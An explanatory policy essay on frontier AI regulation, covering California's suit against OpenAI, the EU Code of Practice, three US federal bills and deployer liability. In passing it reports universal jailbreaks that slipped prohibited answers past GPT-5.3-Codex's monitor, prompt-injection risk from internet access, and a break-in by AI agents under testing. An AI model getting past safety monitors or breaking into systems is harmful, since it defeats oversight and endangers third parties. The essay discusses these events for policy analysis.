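California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In the suit, it also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal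 ground than SB 53, and it doesn't depend on what a company promised in a framework.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

### Reporting before release in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

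The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk, explain which risks it will accept, and allow a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model and the risk assessment before placing the model on the market, although an interim report is sometimes enough at first.

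The company still writes the standard, as in California. The main difference is that an official body receives the detailed reasoning, including parts the public doesn't see, at about the time of release. The developer doesn't have to wait for that body to agree. In its framework, which also serves as its public summary under the Code, OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model would no longer hold. For GPT-5.3-Codex, one such condition could have been evidence that the model could work unsupervised for days.

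The Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is at least 15 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

### Three proposals in Congress

The US has no equivalent federal law. In December 2026 the newsletter Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require before a release.

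| Proposal | Assessment and disclosure | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, risk frameworks, model cards and incident reports in the July version | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under the new regulator | An advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government can block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |

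If officials only have the power to block a model, the developer can release it unless officials find a reason to stop it in time, whereas if the law requires approval, the developer must satisfy officials before release. This difference could decide whether a model is released in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where nobody could measure the relevant ability.

The sponsors have also changed their minds about state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would preempt state laws for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version, like the other two proposals, would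 leave stronger state laws in force, so California could still hold a company accountable for breaking its own framework.

Passage is far from certain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

### Who should write the rule

The best argument for letting companies write the rule is that they know their models and can revise their tests quickly. OpenAI has changed its hacking tests several times since April 2025 as its models improved, and a regulation would probably have lagged behind. The framework has also affected decisions. It calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and in August the company paused its largest training run partly because its Astra models might have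 reached that level in hacking.

But the company also decides when it has done enough. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August without updating the framework to specify safeguards for Critical models. The company had announced new protections, so it didn't simply return to its earlier practice, but it was choosing the standard for restarting while it waited to restart.

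The safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's testers found six universal jailbreaks, methods that consistently got prohibited answers past the monitor under test. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about 10 hours. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its testers had found shouldn't block the release, because it had other protections and could respond after launch. That decision may have been right, but the framework only requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so an outsider can't tell how many jailbreaks should have blocked the release.

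A regulator's rule would apply to every company and would be harder to reinterpret just before a launch. But it couldn't supply a missing test, and a fixed score on today's benchmarks would soon be out of date. The regulator could instead require developers to treat a model as having any ability that would call for more safeguards, unless they can rule it out. OpenAI already does this for hacking. Doing the same for autonomy would have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex without a better test, though it would sometimes require burdensome safeguards for a harmless model.

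Requiring approval before release goes further, and it makes the most sense where a mistake can't be undone. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw one that people have downloaded. Approval would also force the developer and the regulator to agree on what an ambiguous clause means before the model reached the public.

Requiring a regulator's approval would delay releases and depend on officials' expertise. The delay would keep a model from programmers who defend software as well as from hackers. Utah could approve a prescription agent for one task and a fixed list of drugs, but a regulator assessing a general coding agent would have to consider far more uses. Large companies could also absorb the expense more easily than small ones. An expert told Fortune that the stricter rules OpenAI wants from California could hinder its competitors.

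Requiring approval only for public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were still in testing. For internal agents, a default rule on missing evidence and evaluators inside the company seem more useful than release approval. For hosted models like GPT-5.3-Codex, the same rule plus a report to a regulator before release would probably achieve much of what approval would, with less delay. The case for approval is stronger for powerful models that developers intend to let people download.

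### What the deployer adds

These laws apply mainly to the model and its developer, but an agent's risk also depends on what its user connects it to. By default, GPT-5.3-Codex works in a sandbox without network access and can edit files only in the current project. Users can give the cloud version access to chosen websites or to the whole internet. On their own computers, they can approve commands that run outside the sandbox. According to the system card, internet access creates a risk of prompt injection and leaked login credentials.

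OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment when OpenAI makes a significant change to how it deploys a model, but it can't require one each time a customer changes the agent's permissions. SB 53 doesn't cover that customer unless the customer also trains frontier models. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to provide human oversight and keep records for certain high-risk uses, such as hiring. Those duties don't apply yet, and ordinary programming isn't one of those uses.

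The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would encourage developers to test for misalignment and choose safe defaults, and victims could identify the developer more easily than they could trace every configuration. But the developer doesn't choose the permissions a customer gives the model and may not know what they allow.

It would be fairer to require the developer to publish the tools and permissions it tested the agent with, and to hold it responsible for failures within those limits. A deployer that gave the agent more tools or permissions would have to test them itself and accept at least part of the liability. Otherwise, deployers would benefit from the extra access while the developer paid for much of the damage.
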